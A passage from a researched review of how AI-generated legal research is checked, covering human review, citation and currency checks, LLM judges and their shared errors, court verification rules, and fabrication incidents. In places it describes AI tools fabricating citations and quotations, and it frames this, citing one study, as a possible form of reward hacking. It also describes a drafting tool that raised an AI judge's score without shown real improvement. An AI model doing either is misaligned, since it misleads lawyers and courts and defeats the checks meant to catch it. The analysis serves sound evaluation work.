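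The trial also suggests that checking AI's changes in a hurry is risky. At the end, all the students had 20 minutes to revise a memo with AI, and some of the strongest memos got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with little time accepted changes that made their writing less precise.

The time saved also depends on the kind of AI help. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints to work on, some with AI summaries and some with AI highlighting in the text. Highlighting reduced the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries saved no time. This is probably because highlighting directs readers to the original words, whereas careful readers of a summary still have to compare it with the text.

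Worledge and colleagues found a similar benefit from quotes. In their trial, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 debt cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Those who saw the AI's recommendations and supporting quotes needed about 37 seconds for each requirement, compared with 49 seconds for the others, and were 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that they might have avoided without its help.

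The results also suggest that human review took roughly an hour for each extra correct decision. Averaged over the seven requirements, students with the AI were only about one percentage point more accurate than the AI alone. That is about one extra correct decision in every 14 cases, and each case took a little over four minutes to review. The difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance, so the true time per extra correct decision could be much longer or shorter. An hour of review is easier to justify when it prevents a court from wrongly ordering somebody to pay a debt than when it only corrects an address.

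None of these trials measured how much time other people spend dealing with unchecked work. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that when users don't verify AI output, judges, colleagues and clients have to do it for them. For example, if a lawyer skips a five-hour check, and the opposing lawyer and a judge's clerk each have to do it instead, they spend ten hours between them to save the lawyer five.

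## How much of the checking can software do?

Ordinary code can confirm that a citation exists, and a language model can flag many claims that the cited source doesn't support. Software is much less reliable at noticing outdated sources when its records have gaps, and there is little evidence that it can tell when an answer omits relevant law. Even the better automatic checks are safer for deciding which answers a person should read first than for deciding which can go unread.

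### Does the citation exist?

A few lines of code are enough to check a web link. The system in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) passes a link if the website returns the standard status code for success, without involving a language model or a person.

For American court decisions, a program can look up the citation in CourtListener, a free database of opinions. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked legal citations against it in a study of 40,840 citations written by language models. If CourtListener had no match, the study recorded the citation as unverifiable, not fabricated, because the database could be missing a real but obscure opinion. Across academic and legal citations together, it classed 22% as real, 43% as fabricated and 35% as unverifiable. Such a lookup can therefore leave many citations for a person to investigate.

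Code can also check quotations. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds test questions in law, finance and other fields from public documents. Its code rejects any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the source. If legal research tools had to quote the sentence behind each detail, the same check would expose invented details such as the 120-day deadline that Westlaw AI gave for Tennessee.

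*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that language models accept citations to the right case but the wrong page. *Who Checks the Citations?* (June 2026) described checking case citations as still largely manual work by attorneys, law clerks and judges.

Web pages add another difficulty because they can become unavailable. In *L-MARS*, Yuan and Wang (2026) built a system that searches the web and writes legal answers with citations. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) to decide whether each cited page supported its claim. A person then labelled 65 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels, with help from a Claude model that opened the pages and pointed out relevant passages.

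The person and the judge agreed with a kappa of 0.458, below the minimum of 0.55 that Yuan and Wang had set in advance. On 25 of the 65 claims, only one of them could open the page. The two checks used different network settings and slightly different tests for a missing page, and some pages had probably changed between the checks. A tool could avoid much of this problem by saving a dated copy of each source when it writes the answer.

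Access to pages doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though. On the 35 claims where neither the person nor the judge reported a missing page, kappa was 0.518, still below the minimum.

Yuan and Wang also tried replacing dead links automatically. This cut the share of claims with an unreachable citation from 2.4% to 0.9%, but the software dropped any citation it could not replace, and the share of claims with no citation rose from 13% to 37%. Anyone who compares tools by broken links should therefore also count claims without a citation.

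### Is the source still in force?

The obvious way to check whether a source is still current is to look it up in a record of amendments and replacements. Shah and colleagues tested an LLM judge with an incomplete record of this kind. They used internet technical standards because the publisher lists which standard replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, they gave the judge a question with a date, an answer citing the old standard, and the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. The judge had to identify that the old standard was no longer current.

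With a correct record, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 errors. A simple lookup program would have caught all 48, so we can learn little about the judges from this result. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 old standards as in force. The table shows how many of the 24 corresponding errors each judge caught.

| Judge | No record, only the documents | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
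|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge passed the answer without raising any problem. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't lead the judges to catch the errors they had caught without the record.

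A warning that the record was incomplete helped three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, up from none without the warning.

These results suggest keeping the two checks separate. A program looks up the citation in the record, an AI judge compares the documents without access to the record, and a person reads the source if either finds a problem. In this test, the lookup would have caught 24 of the 48 errors and GPT-5.5 or Gemini another 23, for a total of 47. When given the incomplete record, GPT-5.5 caught 33 of the 48 and Gemini 25. The drawback of separate checks would be the 6 or 8 false alarms that these judges raised on updated standards.

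Statutes would probably be harder to check than the documents in this test. The test covered only whole documents that another document had replaced, and most of the pairs had nearly identical titles. Where the titles differed, Claude caught 7 of 15 errors and Gemma caught 2. A legislature often amends a few words within a section, as Vermont's did with its wage test. A judge then has no second document to compare unless somebody has kept the old version. FindLaw's outdated copy of that section could mislead a judge in the same way as the incomplete record.

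### Does the source support the claim?

The usual method is to split the answer into claims and have a language model compare each one with the passage it cites. GANDR, the system Qian and colleagues published in September 2026, does this in five steps.

1. A language model called the Drafter writes the answer in five parts: the conclusion, the legal rule, an explanation, its application to the facts, and the conclusion again. Its instructions require a marker after each claim in the explanation and application, naming one of the retrieved passages.
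2. Ordinary code checks that all five parts are present and in order.
3. A second copy of the same model, called the Critic, receives the question, the passages and the draft. It doesn't receive the Drafter's reasoning, which could lead it to the same mistake. The software splits the explanation and application into single claims, each paired with its citation.
4. The software compares each claim with the cited passage, gives it one of four verdicts and adds a short reason.
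5. If the draft passed the code check in step 2, the system releases it together with the verdicts, however bad they are.

Before settling on the last step, the researchers tried making the system rewrite any answer in which fewer than 95% of the claims passed. It rewrote almost all of the answers, and the share with the right conclusion and traceable citations fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. The verdicts therefore don't improve the answer, but they may show a reader which claims to check.

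To test the verdicts, the researchers compared them with the labels of the two reviewers who had read 148 claims. On the 131 claims where the reviewers agreed with each other, the audit had a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.84 at flagging claims that the reviewers didn't consider fully supported. Only one set of counts fits these scores:

| | Reviewers questioned the claim | Reviewers accepted the claim |
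|---|---|---|
| Audit flagged it | 77 | 19 |
| Audit passed it | 11 | 24 |

The F1 is less impressive than it looks, because a program that flagged every claim would have scored 0.80. The most important figure is in the bottom row: the reviewers questioned 11 of the 35 claims that the audit had passed, or 31%. With so few claims, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 48%, but even 19% is too high for a lawyer to skip checking the claims that passed.

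The recall also depends on the sample, in which the audit had flagged about three-quarters of the claims. Suppose the software passes 80 of every 100 claims in everyday use. At the same rates, it would catch 16 questionable claims and miss 25, a recall of 39%.

The audit was also poor at identifying what was wrong. Its choice among the four labels matched the reviewers' for only 46% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.275.

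None of these figures cover claims that the software left out when it split the answer, because the reviewers worked from its list. In Westlaw AI's answer on food stamp debts in Alaska, for example, the mistake was in the inference. If software split that answer and kept the descriptions of the four provisions but dropped the inference, every claim on the list could pass even though the answer was wrong. GANDR's audit also doesn't split the separate conclusion, so it can catch a bad conclusion only if the same claim appears in the explanation or application.

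Enguehard and colleagues report a review of 212 errors made by LeMAJ, their system for grading answers about contracts. In 41 cases, the software left a point in the answer out of its evaluation. Another 90 errors arose because it was too lenient about missing detail.

### Why agreement falls for whole answers

An AI judge can be right about nearly every item on a checklist and still often be wrong about the answer as a whole. Chen and colleagues tested this with answers to their own questions. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, graded each answer against a checklist, and a third model settled their disagreements. A reviewer with a legal background and one with a finance background graded 60 of the answers, 30 in each field, without seeing the models' grades.

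The judges and the reviewers agreed on 96.7% of the 632 checklist items but on only 81.7% of the whole answers. An answer passes only if every item passes, so one disagreement can change the result. With about 10.5 items per answer, if the disagreements were independent and each one changed the result, agreement on whole answers would be

0.967^10.5 ≈ 70%

The actual figure is higher because the 21 disputed items changed the result for only 11 answers. Some of the items were in the same answer as another disputed item, or in an answer that failed anyway.

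The reviewers passed 92% of the items, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them 92% of the time. The judges caught 38 (75%) of the 51 items that the reviewers failed.

The errors went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. The judges passed 30 of the 60 answers and the reviewers passed 29, so an auditor who wanted only the pass rate could have used either. But the reviewers failed six of the 30 answers that the judges had passed, so a lawyer relying on one of those 30 would have had a one-in-five chance of using an answer that a reviewer would reject.

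Some software judges are stricter than people, which is safer for this purpose. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared one judge's grades with human ratings of GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers. In 10.8% of cases, the judge failed an answer that people accepted, often because it was correct but lacked detail. The judge passed an answer that people rejected in only 0.9% of cases, so people agreed with about 99% of its passes.

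In both studies, the human reviewers had a reference answer, and Chen and colleagues gave the same material to their judges. A lawyer with a new question has no reference answer, so neither result shows how well a judge would do in ordinary legal research.

### Is anything missing?

LeMAJ calculates its scores from the contract, the question and the answer being checked, without needing a reference answer. One of its labels is for missing points.

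Enguehard and colleagues correlated the scores with the grades lawyers had given the same answers on five-point scales. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relationship.

| Score | Robin AI's own contracts | Public contracts (LegalBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Relevance, including omissions | 0.37 | 0.35 |

LeMAJ did better than every other automatic measure in the study, none of which had a correlation above 0.25. But a correlation of 0.37 means its scores account for only about 14% of the variation in the lawyers' scores. The correlation of 0.70 on the public set may be partly due to the 20 wrong or partly wrong answers that the researchers wrote and added to it, since deliberate mistakes may be easier to spot. The main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old, so a current model would probably do better.

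An overall score can also hide the errors that matter most. In one experiment with a smaller, cheaper model, LeMAJ's labels matched the lawyers' 82% of the time. The lawyers marked 24 of their 2,144 points as false, and the model marked none as false. Missing all 24 hardly affected its score because false points were so rare.

The method also helped lawyers agree on whether answers were correct. Two legal experts graded 150 answers on the five-point scales, then again by labelling the points that the software had separated. Their agreement on correctness rose from 77% to 88%, though part of the gain may come from the change in how they recorded their grades. Agreement on relevance rose only from 53% to 54%. Splitting an answer into points makes it easier to agree on whether each point is true, but reviewers can still disagree about what a good answer should have included.

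All of these answers were about single contracts. For research across many documents, the most promising method is a form of the redundant coding long used in legal surveys. In VADE, one AI agent selects the evidence and works out a reference answer. A second agent works out its own answer from the question's objective and the same evidence, without seeing the reference answer. A third compares the two answers. This exposed faults in 16% of the draft questions about law. A legal expert later reviewed 50 finished questions and found a serious problem in only one.

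The second agent can't find a provision that the first one never selected. VADE has other steps that look for such gaps, including one in which an agent searches the sources for omissions that would change the answer, but Chen and colleagues don't report how many it misses. The process is also expensive, using about 24 million tokens (pieces of text that the models read or write) for a typical question, including both writing and checking it.

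### Which answers can people skip?

Enguehard and colleagues propose clearing the answers that LeMAJ scores highly and sending only the rest to lawyers. To be cleared, an answer on Robin AI's contracts needed a perfect score for correctness and at least 0.80 for relevance. On the public contracts, the relevance threshold was 0.85.

| Contracts | Answers cleared | Review time before | Review time after | Saving |
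|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin AI's own, nine types | 270 of 870 | About 107 hours | About 74 hours | 31% |
| Public, first reviewer | 51 of 150 | 8.25 hours | 5.45 hours | 34% |
| Public, second reviewer | 51 of 150 | 7.55 hours | 4.98 hours | 34% |

The paper's advertised saving of "up to 50%" applies only to non-disclosure agreements. For limited partnership agreements, the saving was about 13%.

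The researchers timed the full reviews but only estimated the savings. They assumed the cleared answers would have taken as long to read as the others, but the answers that are easiest to clear are probably also the quickest to read, so the real savings may be smaller. Most of the researchers worked for Robin AI, which sells legal AI. The company's own contracts aren't public, so outsiders can check only the smaller test.

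Triage is useful only if the cleared answers are good. Lawyers gave the 51 cleared answers on public contracts an average of 0.96 for correctness and 0.86 for relevance. An average of 0.96 could mean that two of the 51 were completely wrong, or that eight had a minor error. A company sorting routine contracts might accept either result, but a lawyer advising a client would not accept a completely wrong answer.

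*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) offers a more careful way to set the threshold. People first label a set of citations as supported or unsupported, and the software scores each one for how well the source supports the claim. The user chooses what share of unsupported citations the software must flag. Suppose the labelled set contains 99 unsupported citations and the target is 90%. The software ranks those 99 by score, from lowest to highest, and uses the 90th score as its threshold. It will flag at least 90% of unsupported citations on average, if new citations resemble the labelled ones.

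This works even with a poor judge, but a poor judge will flag so many good citations that it saves little time. The guarantee may also fail when the tool is used in a new state or area of law.

### Can legal AI check itself?

AI tools can now do some of the checking of AI-generated legal answers. This was less clear in 2024, when Magesh and colleagues relied on people to label every answer in their audit. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, the small model o4-mini and two experts graded answers to 101 tasks. The model agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.60 and 0.59). The automated judges in VADE also caught most of the failures that people found.

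Other results support the sceptics. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave GPT-4o the correct analysis and the marking criteria for a Polish legal exam and had it grade AI-written papers. Its scores for the best and worst papers differed by only five points, while the examiners' scores for two of the papers differed by 29. It largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses the examiners had pointed out. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), lawyers clearly preferred one model's answers to another's, but the LLM judge's scores showed no significant difference and were slightly higher on average for the other model.

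GPT-4o is an old model, so the Polish result is weak evidence about current ones. But a newer study, *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), also found that a judge's reliability varies with what it assesses. The study compared a judge's scores for 22 patent drafts with a patent attorney's. The correlation was 0.83 for the quality of the figures but only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, the part of a patent that defines what it protects. The low correlation may partly reflect drafts of similar quality, since the judge's and attorney's scores for claim strength differed by only 0.3 points out of 10 on average. Even so, a lawyer would want evidence that a judge can tell a strong claim from a weak one before relying on its scores.

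A narrower version of the 2024 view still holds. Software can do part of the checking, but no study here shows that it can approve legal answers on its own accurately enough for a client to depend on the result.

### Errors that the tool and the judge share

A second model is most useful as a checker when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and the second catches 80% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model misses two wrong answers. If five of the ten come from an outdated statute that the second model also relies on, it misses those five and one of the others, for a total of six.

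Using the same model to write and check answers is one source of shared errors. GANDR's Critic can't see the Drafter's reasoning, but it has the same training and may misread a passage in the same way. Yuan and Wang sensibly used models from different companies to write and check answers, but this doesn't help when every model receives the same faulty information. For example, the same incomplete record led all four judges to pass standards that had been replaced.

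Agreement between judges can therefore be misleading. When Yuan and Wang had a Claude model relabel 57 claims, its agreement with Gemini had a kappa of 0.66, compared with 0.46 between Gemini and the person. The samples were different, and the 57 claims were probably easier because the software had already found the cited source for each one. Still, if Yuan and Wang had compared only the two models, their judge would have met the minimum of 0.55. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* found no statistically clear difference between eight judges in deciding whether a source supports a claim, which suggests a cheap model may be good enough. But the correct labels in that study came from a panel of six language models, so the judges could score well by sharing the panel's mistakes.

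The risk grows when a tool keeps revising its answer to raise the judge's score. Koike-Akino and colleagues had a drafting tool revise patent applications in response to the judge's comments, and its average score rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 over four rounds. The judge's scores were already an average of 1.85 points higher than the attorney's, and the researchers caution that a better score from the judge doesn't prove that a professional would see an improvement. A team that uses a judge this way should have a different reviewer, ideally a person, assess the final version.

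### Scoring a judge when reviewers disagree

Researchers need correct labels to measure an automated judge's accuracy, but human reviewers often disagree about which labels are correct. Qian and colleagues dropped the disputed claims, which removed the cases the judge was most likely to get wrong.

PRBench instead compares how often the automated judge agrees with experts to how often the experts agree with each other. This is a fairer standard, since a judge can't agree perfectly with two people who disagree. But the standard is easy to meet when the experts rarely agree, and a judge can match their rate of agreement while making worse mistakes.

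*BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, shows that matching human reviewers can be a low bar. The AI judge's average score was almost identical to the reviewers' average, but the reviewers' own scores for the same answer were typically 24 points apart. The researchers therefore added a stricter test, which compares the judge with each reviewer in turn. The judge passes if, in at least half of these comparisons, it matches the other reviewers at least as well as that reviewer does. When the researchers used a single expert's grades as the reference, GPT-5.4 mini passed on answers written by people, with a score of 0.60, but scored zero on answers written by AI. Anyone choosing an AI judge for a legal research tool should therefore test it on AI-written answers.

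Majority votes can also hide disagreement between qualified reviewers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the marking rules left a point open, two examiners adopted one coherent reading and the third adopted another. None of the 26 judges adopted the third examiner's reading. If researchers choose the judge that agrees most with the panel, they will also choose the majority's reading, and people using that judge won't learn that an examiner disagreed.

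Researchers can avoid this by reporting the judge's agreement with each reviewer separately and putting disputed items in their own group. On those items, the judge's most useful output is a statement that the law supports two readings, with the reason for each. A scoring system that accepts only one label would count that output as an error.

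## What must a practising lawyer check, and where do those checks fail?

A lawyer who signs a court document is responsible for its contents, no matter how much of the checking was done by software. American and English courts require lawyers to verify AI research before using it, and some rules from 2026 deal specifically with invented authorities. But in several recent failures, the lawyer cited real law and described it wrongly.

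### What the rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is the main national guidance for lawyers in the United States. According to Williams, the amount of checking required under the opinion depends on the tool and "the specific task that it performs", and a lawyer may check less if earlier testing has given a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

A commentary in the National Law Review objects that this is inconsistent, because the opinion also calls AI tools "a rapidly moving target". A vendor can change the model overnight, so its accuracy last week may not predict its accuracy today. A small sample of correct answers is also weak evidence. A tool that is wrong one time in ten has about a 4% chance of getting 30 answers right in a row. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, a lawyer would need about 300 correct answers in a row, all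 on similar tasks and from the same version of the tool.

Few lawyers can run such a test, and Williams finds that nobody else has supplied the evidence. The New York State Bar Association's AI committee told lawyers to vet tools for reliability, although the association acknowledged that no independent benchmarks were available.

In England, Dame Victoria Sharp's judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) says that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. The High Court's examples include the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments and the databases of reputable publishers. The duty applies even if the tool has been reliable in the past, and it also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. It doesn't depend on the court's description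 of free chatbots as incapable of reliable legal research, which is now dated.

New York and Florida have since added their own rules. New York's Part 161, in force since June 1, 2026, contains a model rule that individual judges can adopt. If a judge adopts it, anyone who files an AI-assisted document must "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Whoever signs the document certifies that review, even if they have no lawyer. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

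Both rules are clearest about invented sources. "Accurately cited" could mean only that the name, volume and page are right, or also that the case supports the lawyer's statement. "Carefully review" is broad enough to cover a wrong description of a real case, but it gives no guidance on how to detect that error.

The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi drafted, but did not adopt, a rule requiring each filer to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text. The court received thirteen public comments. Many commenters argued that lawyers already had a duty to file accurate documents, and the court agreed. A certificate may still be a useful reminder when lawyers sign a filing, but the New York and Florida rules are too new to show whether it reduces mistakes.

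### What Charlotin's database can and can't measure

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known record of AI fabrications in court. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin includes decisions where generative AI produced false content, usually fake citations, and a few where AI use was only alleged. He doesn't try to record every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

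To calculate an error rate, one would need to know how many filings were AI-assisted and how many fabrications nobody noticed. Suppose lawyers and litigants file 100,000 AI-assisted documents. The database would gain 500 cases whether 1% of the documents contain a fabrication and judges discuss half of those, or 10% contain one and judges discuss one in twenty.

Even the number of known cases varies by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin had recorded 1,058 American cases. UNC Law Library found 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw that carried a warning about suspected AI citations. State courts hear far more lawsuits than federal courts, but about two-thirds of Charlotin's American cases came from federal courts, probably because their decisions are easier to search.

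The recent trend is encouraging but uncertain. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models for the decline. If those figures cover the whole database, 944 of its cases date from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of that year, so Charlotin must have found about 230 older cases later. If late discoveries also added one-third to the third-quarter figure, it would rise to about 500 and the decline would disappear.

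Fabrications have probably become rarer as a share of AI-assisted filings, because AI use has grown. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share of text flagged as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But this is reassuring only about errors that courts notice, and a misdescribed case is harder to notice than an invented one.

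The British figures have the same limits. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed incidents by October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 64% and lawyers for 18%, and the rest were mixed or unclear. These shares can't show which group has the higher error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group filed. A separate search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that some of those cases involved nonexistent statutes.

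### Real cases with false descriptions

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a failed citation check in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The plaintiffs' lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, used an AI search tool to help draft a brief and gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The filed brief still contained fabricated quotations and false accounts of what courts had decided. Searching the cited decisions for the quoted words would have exposed the fabricated quotations.

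After the opponents complained, the lawyer acknowledged that he had not verified the citations. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. The corrected version was just as wrong as the first, but software that searches for exact quotations would have flagged only the first.

A corrected document therefore needs a complete new check. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, described another incident in June 2026 in which lawyers replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more of them.

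The federal appeals court that had rejected the certificate dealt with a similar brief in February 2026. Chief Judge Elrod's opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The brief attributed 15 of the quotations to court decisions and one to the opponent's brief. It also described a 1983 decision as reversing a penalty against a lawyer, when the court had upheld it.

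The 21 errors allow a rough comparison of checks. Looking up the case names would probably have caught none of them, because the court didn't identify any of the cited cases as nonexistent. Searching for the quoted words would have caught 16. Catching another four required reading a decision and comparing it with the brief. The last error was a false claim that the other side had never served a particular motion, and catching it required checking the case file. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a real case cited for the wrong proposition will also pass KeyCite, Westlaw's tool for checking whether a case is still good law.

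When the court asked how the lawyer had verified the brief, she named several websites but described no steps, and the court concluded that she had taken none. Two of the services were generative AI products, so if she did rely on their summaries, she was checking one AI's text against another's. Judges or their staff looked through the summaries of the cited cases on the other sites, and the court then fined her $2,500.

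A lawyer can also easily consult a second AI tool by accident, because typing a case's name into a search engine may bring up an AI answer at the top of the page. In November 2026, two English judges called a senior prosecutor's explanation for citing an invented case "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to an extract in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

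A legal database is much safer, but it can still make a fake case look real. In 2023 both Westlaw and Lexis briefly imported the text of a fake case that a judge had attached to his opinion as a warning. According to UNC Law Library, both have also occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation number. A reviewer who sees a working link should check that the case name matches, then read the decision.

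### A statute that said "may"

In *Ayinde*, a barrister misstated a statute, though the five invented cases in the same document attracted more attention. The client, a homeless man, wanted the London Borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. The barrister wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during such a review, but the section provides that the council "may" do so.

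The citation was correct and the section was about the right subject, but the difference between "may" and "requires" changes what the claimant has to prove. If the council has a duty to house him, he need only show that it didn't. If it has a choice, he has to show that it chose unlawfully.

The law centre that had hired the barrister didn't normally check the citations of specialist counsel. When the council's solicitor reported that he couldn't find five cases, the centre asked the barrister for copies that day and again the next day. This was a sensible check, but the barrister sent none. A month after the first request, the centre sent the council a reply, written by the barrister, that treated the problem as one of citation errors. The supervising solicitor had changed only "me" and "I" to "we".

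The court ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI for her research, although she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The centre now requires staff to check every citation from counsel. That should catch invented cases, but it will catch a mistake like the one about section 188(3) only if staff also read the statute.

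The council's solicitor found both kinds of error, which is why the court learned of them. Some American judges now expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. ABA Journal reports that a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not done so. Opponents have a strong motive to look for mistakes, but relying on them makes their clients pay for the checking and doesn't catch errors in advice that never reaches a court.

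### How people without lawyers check

People without a lawyer often have nobody to check an AI's answer for them. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 Reddit posts, dated January 2023 to January 2026, by people who had used AI for a real legal matter. The writers of 77% of the posts described using AI to draft documents such as demand letters and court filings.

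In about 27 of the accounts (17.3%), users reported independent verification, which could mean consulting another AI model, a legal source or a professional. Fifteen accounts described comparing AI models, which can make the same mistakes. So perhaps as few as a dozen people reported looking at the law or asking a professional.

In 30 threads, people posted the AI's answer and asked other Reddit users about it while they could still act differently. This check was better in legal forums, where about two-thirds of the reactions discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in forums about AI tools. The twenty most-discussed posts received 82.5% of all reactions, and the others averaged about seven each.

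Most of the other accounts didn't mention checking. Owens and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have checked without writing about it, so 17.3% is a minimum for this group. Reddit users who write about AI may also differ from other AI users.

Good outcomes are weak evidence that the advice was right. Among posts that described a clear result, favourable accounts outnumbered unfavourable ones by about 20 to 1. But people may prefer to write about their successes, and an opponent can give in without checking the law. One landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter that cited the law.

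Half of the 18 people whose opponent was an individual without a lawyer reported success, compared with about a quarter of the 31 whose opponent had a lawyer. Perhaps the lawyers noticed weak claims, but the disputes involving them may also have been harder to win, and both groups are small.

For someone without a lawyer, the most useful habit is probably to open the cited statute on an official website and look for the sentence that supports the answer. This is free and often quick. It would show if the AI had turned a "may" into a "must", but it wouldn't reliably reveal a more specific rule in another chapter.

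### Which audit habits could lawyers adopt?

A lawyer usually works alone against a deadline, without the blind second reader an auditor may have. The lawyer has also already read the tool's answer and may want it to be true. These conditions make it easy to open a source, recognise the topic and move on without checking that the source supports the answer.

The table adapts some audit habits to a brief with 20 citations. Reading the cited passages takes 100 minutes at five minutes each, and the lawyer has to read them anyway. All the times are assumptions.

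| Audit habit | Version for a lawyer | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the source independently | Read it before rereading the draft, write one sentence on what it establishes, then compare | 20 minutes |
| Keep the evidence | Save the supporting passage and the date of the check | 20 minutes |
| Use a blind second reader | Give a colleague the three most important sources and a question about each, without the draft | 45 minutes |
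| Recheck after finding a problem | Reopen every source if one citation proves false | 100 minutes, when needed |

The first habit is the most useful for the effort it takes. A lawyer who had read section 188(3) and written "the council may provide housing" would probably have noticed the word "requires" in the draft. The habit also works for someone who has no colleague to ask.

A blind second reading costs more, so it is best saved for authorities on which the case depends. The instructions matter as much as the extra person. A junior asked to "check the cites" in a finished brief may only confirm names and page numbers, but has to read the decision if handed it with the question "Did the court uphold the penalty?"

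A random sample of a brief's citations can easily miss the few that are false, but a supervisor could still check a sample to see whether a junior's review was thorough. Firms could also test their procedures by planting a few false descriptions in a practice brief, as long as nobody could mistake it for one that is ready to file.

Saved passages would let a lawyer explain how she verified a brief, as the court in *Fletcher* asked one to do. They could also supply some of the evidence that Opinion 512 assumes lawyers have. One lawyer may never collect 300 checked answers on similar tasks from the same version of a tool, but a firm with 50 lawyers would need only six from each. The firm would have to record the task, the tool's version and every error, and remove confidential details before sharing the results. It would also need to research some questions from scratch to count what the answers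 omitted.
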